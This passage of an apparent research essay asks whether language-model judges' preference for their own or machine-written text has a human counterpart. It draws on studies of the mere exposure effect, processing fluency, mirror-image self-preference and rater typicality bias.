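Here a is the liking after one exposure, and b is the gain from each doubling of the number of exposures. If b is 0.3 points, going from one exposure to two adds 0.3 points, and so does going from 10 to 20.

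Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis combined 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in liking.

Exposure to an item can make people like it more even when they don't recognise it. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) showed 24 people irregular octagons for one millisecond each. When the participants later chose between an octagon they had been shown and a new one, they identified the old one 48% of the time, about what guessing would give, but preferred it 60% of the time. Bornstein found that exposure had a larger effect on liking when people had perceived the items without awareness than when they had consciously seen them. He and D'Agostino then compared 5-millisecond flashes with half-second exposures in the laboratory, and the flashes again had the larger effect.

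Not everyone has been able to reproduce these results. In *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, Fox and Burns report three experiments that showed no increase in liking for items participants hadn't recognised. In four online experiments with younger and older adults, Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) found that seeing neutral faces repeatedly didn't make people like them more. Their analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no effect over the possibility that they had missed one.

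In *Liking words as a function of the experienced frequency of their occurrence*, Sluckin, Colman and Hargreaves tested words ranging from very unfamiliar to very familiar and found that liking first rose with familiarity and then fell. They suggested that earlier studies disagreed about whether people like familiar things more or less because each may have covered a different part of this curve. *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect*, a later meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, found the same rise and fall for visual items but not for sounds.

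If boredom makes people like things less after many exposures, familiarity is a less obvious explanation for the handwriting results. A person has seen her own handwriting many thousands of times, so she might be expected to like it less than a stranger's. Reversing the handwriting to disguise it also made it less familiar, perhaps enough that familiarity still added to liking. The familiarity explanation is easier to defend for voices, where there is no such decline in liking.

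In all these experiments, people came to like the same items they had seen. Someone who rereads a forgotten essay has seen it before too, but a judge may also favour new text that only resembles what it knows. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) tested whether liking extends this far by showing people strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then asking them to rate new strings. The participants had learned something about which letters tend to follow which, and they preferred new strings that obeyed the rules to new strings that broke them. A similar effect appeared with abstract visual patterns.

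Whether people like something that resembles what they know depends partly on how well they know the originals. Halberstadt, Winkielman and colleagues studied computer blends of faces, which people often find more attractive than the original faces. They proposed that a blend feels familiar because it resembles many faces that a person knows only slightly. When participants had first learned the individual faces thoroughly, the blends felt less familiar, and participants rated them less attractive than the originals.

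### From easy to good

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) argued that people like familiar things because they like whatever is easy to process. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. In their account, repetition increases fluency, as do clear print, strong contrast and symmetry.

The explanation is that a person takes in a shape slightly faster when she has seen it before, and this ease feels mildly pleasant. When an experimenter asks whether she likes the shape, she consults how she feels and misattributes the pleasant feeling to the shape's merits, when it came from having seen the shape before.

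Researchers disagree about whether ease of processing is pleasant in itself. One view is that it is neutral and people interpret it according to the question they are asked. Mandler, Nakamura and Van Zandt (1987) found that people picked the shape they had already seen both when asked which was brighter and when asked which was darker, which fits this view. But participants didn't pick the old shape when asked which they disliked more, which suggests that ease isn't entirely neutral. Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001) found more activity in the muscles people use to smile when participants looked at pictures that were easier to process, before they had rated anything.

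Some of the experiments used written text, which makes them more like the work of a language-model judge. Reber and Schwarz (1999) printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and people were more likely to believe the easily read ones. In McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), people rated rhyming sayings such as "Woes unite foes" as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning, such as "Woes unite enemies".

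Oppenheimer (2006) ran the closest human equivalent of the synonym experiment that Mahbub and Feng later ran on models. He replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer ones from a thesaurus. The more words he replaced, the less willing student readers were to admit the applicant. A thesaurus often supplies words that don't quite fit, so the replacements may have made the essays worse. To avoid this problem, he also used two published translations of the same passage by Descartes. Readers thought the author was more intelligent when they read the simpler translation.

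People should stop misattributing the ease once they see where it comes from. Someone who knows that a shape feels familiar because the experimenter has shown it to her ten times can discount the feeling. Bornstein and D'Agostino used this discounting to explain why exposure has more effect on items that people don't recognise. In their 1994 experiment, participants who were told they had seen the items before rated them lower than participants who believed the items were new. When McGlone and Tofighbakhsh told readers to separate what a saying claimed from how poetic it sounded, the advantage of the rhyming versions shrank.

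Huntley observed that people judge their own work more moderately once they recognise it, and he attributed this to modesty. Discounting is another possible explanation. A person who recognises her own handwriting knows why it feels familiar, and may discount that feeling even if she isn't concerned with how she looks to others. This would reduce the liking that familiarity produces, but ownership makes people value a thing more, so the two effects could oppose each other when someone recognises her own work.

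### The face in the mirror

Familiarity and ownership are hard to separate because a person's own things are usually familiar to her. Mita, Dermer and Knight (1977) separated them by photographing women and printing each picture normally and reversed. The reversed print showed the face a woman knew from the mirror, and the normal print showed the face her friends saw, so a hair parting on the left in one was on the right in the other. In two small studies, the women tended to prefer the reversed print, while people close to them tended to prefer the normal one.

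Both prints show the same woman's face, so pride in her appearance can't explain why she prefers one of them. The viewers had opposite preferences, so the explanation can't be that one print was the better picture either. The viewers differ in which version they have seen more often, which makes the study some of the clearest evidence that people favour a version of something of their own because it is familiar.

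Phones and video calls have since given people many more views of themselves, some reversed and some not. In *Continued preference for reversed images of self*, Huang, Suchow and Haberman (2024) report that people still prefer reversed images of themselves. In *A reflection on faces seen under mirror reversal*, participants found normal pictures of themselves less pleasant and less like themselves than reversed ones. This pattern disappeared for pictures of close friends.

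The results for friends only partly support the exposure explanation, which predicts that people will prefer the normal picture of a friend as strongly as the reversed picture of themselves. The researchers propose that people have an especially strong mental image of their own face, and that an unfamiliar view of it makes the asymmetries stand out. If so, the preference still depends on familiarity, but familiarity with one's own face matters more than familiarity with other people's.

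Familiarity and ownership predict different preferences for recorded voices. A speaker hears her own voice partly through the bones of her skull, so a recording of it sounds strange to her, while a friend's recording sounds much as usual. If only familiarity with the sound mattered, people should prefer a friend's recording to their own. *I like my voice better* didn't include this comparison, but *Mechanism underlying the self-enhancement effect of voice attractiveness evaluation* (2020) had participants rate their own voice, a friend's voice and strangers' voices to separate familiarity from a general tendency to see oneself positively. Participants again overrated their own voices.

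Familiarity could still contribute, because a recording changes the tone of a speaker's voice but keeps the accent, rhythm and length of pauses, which the speaker knows better than anyone.

People can also favour something of their own without noticing it. Nuttin (1985) found that people like the letters in their own names more than other people like the same letters, and that they typically don't know why. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, treat this kind of result as evidence that attitudes towards the self can affect judgments without a person's awareness. However, someone named Anna who prefers the letter A still knows that it is in her name, and is unaware only of its influence on her choice. The participants in Wolff's experiments didn't know that the handwriting was theirs, which makes their case closer to a blind evaluation.

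### Predicting one's own throws

A person may find her own work easy to process even if she has never observed it from the outside. Knoblich and Flach (2001) filmed people throwing darts and later showed them clips that ended before the dart landed. Each of the 104 participants watched either herself or someone else and predicted which part of the board the dart would hit. Participants predicted their own throws more accurately than other people's.

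Knoblich and Flach explain this by proposing that watching a movement engages some of the same machinery that plans movements. When a woman watches a throw, her motor system predicts the result as though she were throwing, and its habits match the thrower's more closely if the throw is her own. Visual familiarity is a less likely explanation, because people seldom see themselves throw darts from the side.

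Repp and Knoblich (2004) tested whether such a match also lets people recognise their own actions. They recorded 12 pianists playing 12 excerpts of mostly unfamiliar music. Several months later, each pianist heard everyone's performances and rated on a 5-point scale how likely it was that she was the player. The pianists gave their own performances higher ratings than anyone else's. They still recognised themselves after the researchers removed differences in tempo and loudness, which left mainly the fine timing of the notes and how the pianists joined or separated them.

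The pianists had played half the excerpts on a silent keyboard, so they had never heard those performances, but they recognised these about as well as the others. Memory of the sound therefore can't explain the result. The pianists could instead have recognised playing that matched their own way of playing.

Neither study measured liking. According to fluency theory, people should find an action easier to follow, and so more pleasing, when they can predict it well, but this is an inference from other experiments. An expert might also find a perfectly predictable performance dull. The evidence so far shows that producing something helps people predict and recognise it, but not whether it makes them judge it more favourably.

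Liking may also have influenced which performances the pianists claimed as their own. Epley and Whitchurch (2008) blended photographs of people with more attractive or less attractive faces and asked them to pick out the original. People tended to choose a version that made them look better than they did. If the pianists likewise claimed the playing they liked best, a shared standard of quality could not have led them all to the right answer, since each rated her own playing highest. But each might have liked her own way of phrasing and so correctly claimed the performances that had it. Language models that label whichever text they prefer as their own could also be right because they like their own style, without recognising the text.

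### Raters who favour probable text

Companies pay people to compare answers written by language models. Because the raters didn't write the answers themselves, these comparisons can show whether human readers favour predictable text in general. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this preference "typicality bias" in *Verbalized Sampling*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and used a base model, which is trained only to predict text, to measure how probable each answer was. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful.

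Zhang and colleagues describe the rating of an answer as

r = true quality + α × log p(before tuning)

where α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If α is positive, raters reward an answer for being probable as well as for being good. Substituting this r into the equation for tuning on human ratings given earlier produces

log p(after tuning) = (1 + α/β) × log p(before tuning) + (true quality)/β + c

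The factor in front of the first logarithm is greater than 1, so tuning makes probable answers more probable even when they are no better. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, equally good, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If α equals β, the factor is 2, and tuning squares the probabilities before rescaling them. The new probabilities are 0.36/0.52 and 0.16/0.52, or about 0.69 and 0.31.

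*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect of raters' liking for the conventional, since even a perfect estimate of their preferences would include it. But the matched pairs don't prove that raters like typical text because it is typical. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and a clear answer may well be more probable. We can't tell how much of the raters' preference would remain after controlling for such differences.

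Human readers' liking for predictable text also seems to have a limit, as does their liking for repeated words and pictures. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites 2020 work led by a different Zhang, which found that the quality of machine-written text falls when the text is very improbable or very probable. The least probable text tends to be incoherent, and the most probable is often repetitive.

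A base model's probabilities reflect the writing of many people, whereas an individual rater may write unusually. Typicality bias therefore doesn't show that people prefer text that is predictable to them in particular.

Training could pass this human preference on to models by changing what they write or what they favour as judges. The subtitle of *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that training after the base stage makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If that holds generally, judges that favour predictable text probably acquired most of that preference while learning to predict text, before any human rater had compared their answers.

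## Whether the model bias has a human counterpart

Two biases can be counterparts in at least four ways. They may involve the same behaviour, as when a person and a model each rate their own essay above an equally good one. The same conditions may trigger them, so that removing the author's name or disguising the text stops both. They may work by the same process, such as mistaking ease of reading for merit. Or they may serve the same function, such as maintaining a good opinion of oneself.

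Even among people, biases that look alike can have different causes. Couples who overclaim housework seem to do so because they remember their own work best, while drivers who overrate their driving seem to neglect other people's skill and probably also want to think well of themselves.

Similar behaviour in people and models may not serve the same purpose. Beggan gave people a drinks sleeve, and they liked it more if they had just failed at a task, which suggests that liking it made them feel better about themselves. A model that raises its score for a text labelled as its own behaves similarly under similar conditions, but the higher score may not benefit the model.

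### The case that people have nothing like it

One could argue that the model bias is unlike anything human because it works by a process that people lack. On this view, models favour their own text, even when nobody tells them it is theirs, because it is predictable to the network that wrote it, whereas human egocentric biases depend on a person's belief that something is hers.

The claim that models favour their *own* text is less secure than it sounds, because they may favour text by any model. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models describe 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films that people had already described. The same five models then chose between a human description and a machine one, in both orders and without labels. They usually chose the machine's. As every model judged every model's text, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written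 Text*, could use the published counts to check whether each model had a special liking for its own:

share choosing the machine text = average + writer + judge + γ × own

Here "writer" is how attractive a model's text is to all the judges, "judge" is how much a judge favors machine text in general, and "own" is 1 when the writer and judge are the same model. In this design, γ is the average share for models judging their own text minus the average share for all other pairings.

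On products, the two averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, so γ was 1.3 points. It was −1.0 on papers, 5.4 on films and 1.9 overall. To see how easily chance could produce the overall figure, Żatuchin recalculated γ for all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five writers, and 17 of them gave a γ at least as large. The study would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The five models date from 2024 or earlier.

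The films are the least clear case. The models wrote those summaries from only the title and year, so a model may have preferred its own summary because it matched what the model had already learned about the plot. A similar problem affects a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions from two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Żatuchin applied the same formula to this study and got a γ of 0.148. A passage that a model writes to answer a question restates what the model has already learned. Passages by other models in the same family also did nearly as well as the model's own.

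Defenders of the argument can reply that other judges favour their own text specifically. In Roytburg and colleagues' strictest comparison, three large judges still favoured their own wrong answers over other models' equally wrong answers by 8 to 13 points. The argument may apply to such judges, but the preference to be explained in Laurito and colleagues' five models is for machine-written prose in general.

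Predictability is also only one possible cause. It didn't account for all the leniency that Pombal and colleagues' judges showed towards their own code, and nobody outside OpenAI could measure predictability for GPT-4. Lehr and colleagues also mention the shared-style explanation, and compare the model to a writer who imitates an author she admires.

*Beyond the Surface* offers some evidence about style. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how much more often a judge picked its own text than a panel of outside models picked that same text. The gap was 18.7 percentage points when the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared its answers with those of the 70B version. It fell to 7.2 points after another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same "attractive" style.

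However, a judge that guesses picks its own text half the time. If the panel prefers that text in only 30% of pairs, guessing produces a gap of 20 points. Rewriting probably improves the weaker answers more, so the panel might then prefer the judge's text in 43% of pairs. The gap would shrink to 7 points even though the judge was still guessing. A small base model with two worked examples in its prompt may be close to guessing.

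If style turns out to be the cause, the case against a human counterpart is only slightly weaker, because a judge can favor a style it shares with the writer without taking the text as its own. Recognition would weaken the case more, because a judge that rates a text higher after classifying it as its own is acting much more like a proud author. The training experiments by St. Amand and colleagues suggest that recognition can raise a judge's rating of its own text, but not that it usually does.

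The claim that egocentric bias in people depends on a belief about ownership conflicts with the experiments on disguised voices and handwriting, in which people tended to favour their own samples without recognising them. Defining egocentric bias so that it requires such a belief would save the claim but make the conclusion much weaker. A woman who likes her own reversed handwriting more than a stranger's is still favouring her own work, whatever we call the bias, and her situation is the one most like a blind evaluation.

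So the argument can show at most that the model bias differs from human *ownership* effects. Showing that people have nothing like it would also require ruling out a match with processing fluency, and the two are fairly similar. Both models and people tend to rate something more highly when it is easier for them to process. For both, ease of processing could be a low-effort and often accurate clue to quality, since competent prose tends to be easier to predict and read than muddled prose.

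The main difference is why the material is easy to process. People in exposure experiments like an octagon because they have seen it before. A model's weights don't change when it writes a summary, so the summary is predictable to it because of tendencies it already had. Something similar happens in people. Knoblich and Flach's dart players predicted their own throws best, although they had rarely seen themselves throw, and Gordon and Holyoak's participants liked new letter strings that followed rules they had absorbed. But a person has always changed at least slightly by the time she rereads her work, while a model's weights are the same.

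People also discount the feeling of ease when they learn its source, and they can grow bored with what they know too well. Researchers could test for this discounting in a model by warning it, before it judges texts, that one may seem better only because it is in the model's own style. If the model then also lowered its scores for predictable text by other writers, its response would resemble human discounting, though it might just be following a hint.

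### The case that it is the human bias at second hand

The opposite argument is that models picked up the human bias from people, because they learn from human writing and developers tune them on human ratings. The evidence is that both models and people favor what they are led to believe is theirs. Model judges rate the same text higher when the prompt calls it their own, and they favor the name of whichever model the prompt tells them they are. People likewise stay closer to an estimate with their name on it, even if they never made it, and come to prefer a face they wrongly believe they chose.

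One result by Lehr and colleagues suggests that the model bias resembles the human one in more than the final score. They had models match names with good and bad words, and also with words for "me" and "not me". GPT-4o linked GPT with "me" 98.1% of the time when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but 5.8% of the time when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Its preference for GPT's name also fell. When the prompt identified Gemini 2.0 Flash as ChatGPT, both measures shifted only about halfway, and the model still linked its own name with "me" 44.4% of the time. Preference for a name thus rose and fell with self-identification, as we would expect if the model links "me" with "good" and the prompt determines what "me" refers to.

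One sentence in a prompt can change what a language model treats as itself, but no person comes to believe that she is somebody else because of one sentence. Lehr and colleagues point out that nobody could run this experiment on people. The nearest human experiments are those in which a schoolboy is told that he belongs to the Klee group, or a woman is told that a triangle represents her. These assignments also take a minute and have no history behind them, so speed alone is no reason to deny that the model bias has a human counterpart. Still, the boy gains a group without ceasing to be himself.

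A model also risks nothing and works for nothing in these experiments, which rules out a match with some human ownership effects. Norton and colleagues' participants valued a storage box more only if they had finished building it, and loss aversion applies only to someone who has to give something up. But Beggan's participants liked a gift more even though they had neither worked for it nor faced losing it, and his experiment is the best human match for a label that reads "your own selection".

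Lehr and colleagues list other things that models lack, including a childhood in which an identity develops, a body, lasting relationships and an evolutionary history in which self-love helped survival. These are good reasons to doubt that models acquired the bias in the way people did, or that it serves the same purpose for them. But models could still have copied it from people, just as someone can learn to say "touch wood" from her parents without fearing what happens if she doesn't.

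Another result fits the argument poorly. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), Guey and Bougault offered models a correction to a draft the models had just written in the same conversation, and offered the same correction to a fresh model that had not seen the draft being written. They used a program to confirm that the correction was an improvement. If models favored their own work as people favor their own estimates, the writer should have refused good corrections more often. Across four model families, they found no detectable difference. According to Żatuchin, though, the study could have missed an effect of under 13 points, and a correction that a program can verify leaves less room for attachment than a guess about life expectancy in Russia.

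### Where a model would have learned it

The claim that models learned the bias from people is the least tested part of the argument. To test it, researchers need to compare base models with tuned versions of the same models. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a related comparison in which 77 models completed sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some of the tuned ones, favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged other groups.

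Models can evidently learn to favour a group from human writing alone, but that group needn't include the model. A base model that continues "We are" with praise is predicting what people write about themselves, and it would presumably do the same for football supporters or Norwegians. Preferring text labelled as its own is a different task, and a model could do either without the other.

*Beyond the Surface* compares base and tuned models on their own text, though without labels. The gap between judge and panel was 25.6 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2 for the tuned version when the judges' rivals were models of similar size. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that self-preference is present before tuning and that tuning doesn't necessarily make it worse. But the base model may again have been guessing. If its preference is real, a liking for predictable text would explain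 it at least as well as a bias copied from people.

The missing experiment would have the base and tuned versions of a model rate the same text, labeled once as the model's own and once as someone else's. This is awkward to run on a base model, which hasn't been trained to treat "you" as a reference to itself. Researchers could instead write the test as a document in which a narrator rates an essay, described as either her own or a colleague's, and have the model fill in the score. If base models gave the essay a higher score when it was the narrator's own, they would have learned the pattern from human writing. Tuning might then only have taught the model to apply that pattern to its own text.

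An effect that appeared only after tuning would be harder to interpret. Some tuning uses human ratings, but developers also decide what character an assistant should have, and a company might train its model to speak well of the company's products. A bias produced by such training would also come from people, but it would resemble a sales policy more than human self-love.

### Two biases under one name

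One argument is mostly about experiments in which the judge reads unlabelled text, and the other is mostly about experiments in which the judge reads a label or a name. Both could therefore be right about their own evidence, and "self-preference" could refer to two or more biases, each with a different human counterpart or none.

The labelled and unlabelled effects can occur separately. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, preference in the blind round was close to zero after the researchers excluded the two least discerning judges, but the label moved all ten judges' scores in the same direction. In people, familiarity can similarly have an effect apart from ownership, since the women in the mirror-photograph study tended to prefer the more familiar of two pictures that were equally their own.

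A simple formula can show what each position predicts:

score = quality + a × predictable + b × own + c × (predictable × own)

"Predictable" is 1 if the text is predictable to the judge and 0 if it is surprising. "Own" is 1 if the judge takes the text to be its own, whether from a label or by recognition, and 0 if it takes the text to be another's. If only familiarity matters, b and c are 0. If only ownership matters, a and c are 0. If the two biases are separate, a and b are positive and c is 0. The last term allows for discounting, in which a judge that takes a text to be its own attributes the ease of reading to having written it, and so gives that ease less weight. In that case c is negative.

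The table uses the invented values a = 0.4, b = 0.3 and, for discounting, c = −0.2. Each entry is the number of points the judge adds to the score the text deserves.

| Text is | Judge takes it to be | Familiarity only | Ownership only | Two separate biases | Two biases with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Its own | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Predictable | Another's | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
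| Surprising | Its own | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Surprising | Another's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, predictable text that the judge takes to be its own gets the highest score, though under the single-cause accounts it ties with another row. The usual experiment compares such text with surprising text by somebody else, so a preference for the former does little to show which account is right. Comparing the two middle rows is more useful. A judge responds more to familiarity if it scores predictable text by others above surprising text of its own, and more to ownership if it does the reverse.

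Discounting would make the label affect scores less for predictable text than for surprising text. With the values above, changing the label from "another's" to "your own" adds 0.3 points to a surprising text's score but only 0.1 to a predictable one's. This pattern in a model would be some of the better evidence for a shared process, since people's discounting depends on working out why something feels familiar. But a ceiling on the scores could produce the same pattern if the predictable texts were already near the top of the scale.

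A text's predictability and the judge's belief about who wrote it are hard to vary independently. A judge that identifies its own text by its predictability may not accept a label attributing a very predictable text to another author. To check, researchers would need to ask the judge who it thinks wrote the text, in a separate session with the same label. An effect of shared style could also be mistaken for an effect of familiarity, unless some of the predictable texts were in a style that the judge doesn't use.

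### People and models on the same task

Laurito and colleagues also asked thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, to choose between human and machine descriptions without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine's description.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
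| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues measure bias as how much more often models chose machine text than people did. The difference is very large for products, but it is a valid measure of bias only if people's choices are a good guide to quality, and the study's six human assistants are a small sample. They also chose GPT-4's text more than half the time for papers and films, so people don't seem to have a general preference for human-written text comparable to the models' preference for machine text.

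Other studies find people more favourable to machine prose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific passages that a language model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement. They still preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases, and often had no clear preference. A subgroup of the raters expressed generally negative views of machine writing, but the raters apparently still liked it when they couldn't be sure that a model had written it.

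Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, compared people and models more closely by varying both the true author of a text and the author named on its label. Forty people and eight models rated their trust in answers to health questions, half written by professionals and half by GPT-4o. Each answer was labelled "human" or "AI", correctly or incorrectly. On a 5-point scale, people gave an average of 3.80 to answers labelled human and 3.67 to those labelled AI. By true author, their averages were 3.85 for GPT-4o's answers and 3.62 for the professionals'. The models also gave higher ratings to answers labelled human and to answers GPT-4o had written.

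People trust the label "human" more than the label "AI", possibly out of loyalty to their own kind. All eight models also trusted the "human" label more, even though "AI" names their own kind. We would expect this of systems that had learned from human writing which label deserves more trust. The models' behaviour matches people's, but if loyalty explains the human ratings, the models have copied the preference for the "human" label without the loyalty behind it.

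The eight judges' preference for GPT-4o's answers isn't strictly self-preference either, since only one of the judges was GPT-4o. The judges may have preferred those answers because they were better than the professionals'. Experts checked that the two sets of answers matched in length, format and relevance, but not that they were equally good.

Sun and colleagues also looked for a shared process. They tracked people's eyes, and in six open models they measured attention, the weight that a network gives to each earlier token as it computes the next one:

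density = attention to a region / number of tokens in that region

People looked at the label more often when it was "human" and read the answer more closely when it was "AI". The models' pattern looked similar, with denser attention on the label than on the answer, especially when the label was "human". Dense attention doesn't imply trust, though, because a meaningless placeholder in the label's position drew the densest attention of all. Sun and colleagues don't assume that eye movements and network attention correspond directly.

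People and models don't reliably behave alike either. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People who were told that a human had written the comments gave the fallacious ones an average of 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.53 from those told that an AI had written them and 2.40 from those told nothing about the author. The label barely affected the ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

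The difference may lie in the questions. A reader who can't check a piece of health advice has some reason to consider who wrote it, but an argument from tradition is equally bad whoever makes it. Models that used the label only for the health advice would be behaving fairly sensibly, while the people in Nahar and colleagues' study would not. The models' behaviour would then be better explained by a learned rule about when authorship matters than by a general bias towards human work.

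None of these experiments had both people and models judge their own writing, and a published study that does is hard to find. Researchers could run one with existing methods. People and models would answer the same 50 questions, writing a paragraph for each. Some months later, they would rate their own answers and others that independent readers had found equally good, with a true authorship label, a false one or none. The people would also say which answers they thought were theirs, and their reading times would give a rough measure of how easily they processed each text. Researchers could then fill in the same prediction table for both groups.

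### From a bias to the concepts behind it

Even if such an experiment found that the model bias has no human counterpart in any of the four senses, models might still judge text with concepts of clarity, relevance and originality like ours. A concept and a bias are different parts of a judgment. For example, a teacher who marks her own pupils too kindly can agree entirely with a fairer colleague about what makes an essay clear. In the formula above, a difference between people and models in a, b or c is therefore no evidence of whether they mean the same thing by "quality".

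The reverse inference, from a shared bias to shared concepts, is no better. The retriever ANCE gave higher scores to more predictable versions of the same document, much as people are more likely to believe a statement in easily read print. ANCE only returns a relevance score, and few people would conclude from this similarity that it has a concept of truth, so a shared bias can't be strong evidence of shared concepts in a chat model either.

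*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* takes a common middle position, that models have no true cognition but can show traits that functionally mirror human tendencies. Experiments can measure this similarity, but a study of biases cannot support or refute the claim that models lack cognition without some account of what cognition requires.

The lack of a human counterpart would show that a system can favour its own work without recognising it as its own, and "narcissism" would then be the wrong word for the bias. Remedies designed for people might also not work on models. For example, taking the names off exam papers helps with markers who favour pupils they know, but it can't correct a model that favours predictable wording.

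To find out whether models share our concepts, researchers would have to study how models use them. A person who calls a proof clear usually expects a student to follow it, can say which step would become obscure if a line were missing, and withdraws the word if she finds that the proof seemed clear only because she already knew the result. Whether a model overrates its own proofs doesn't settle whether it can do these things.
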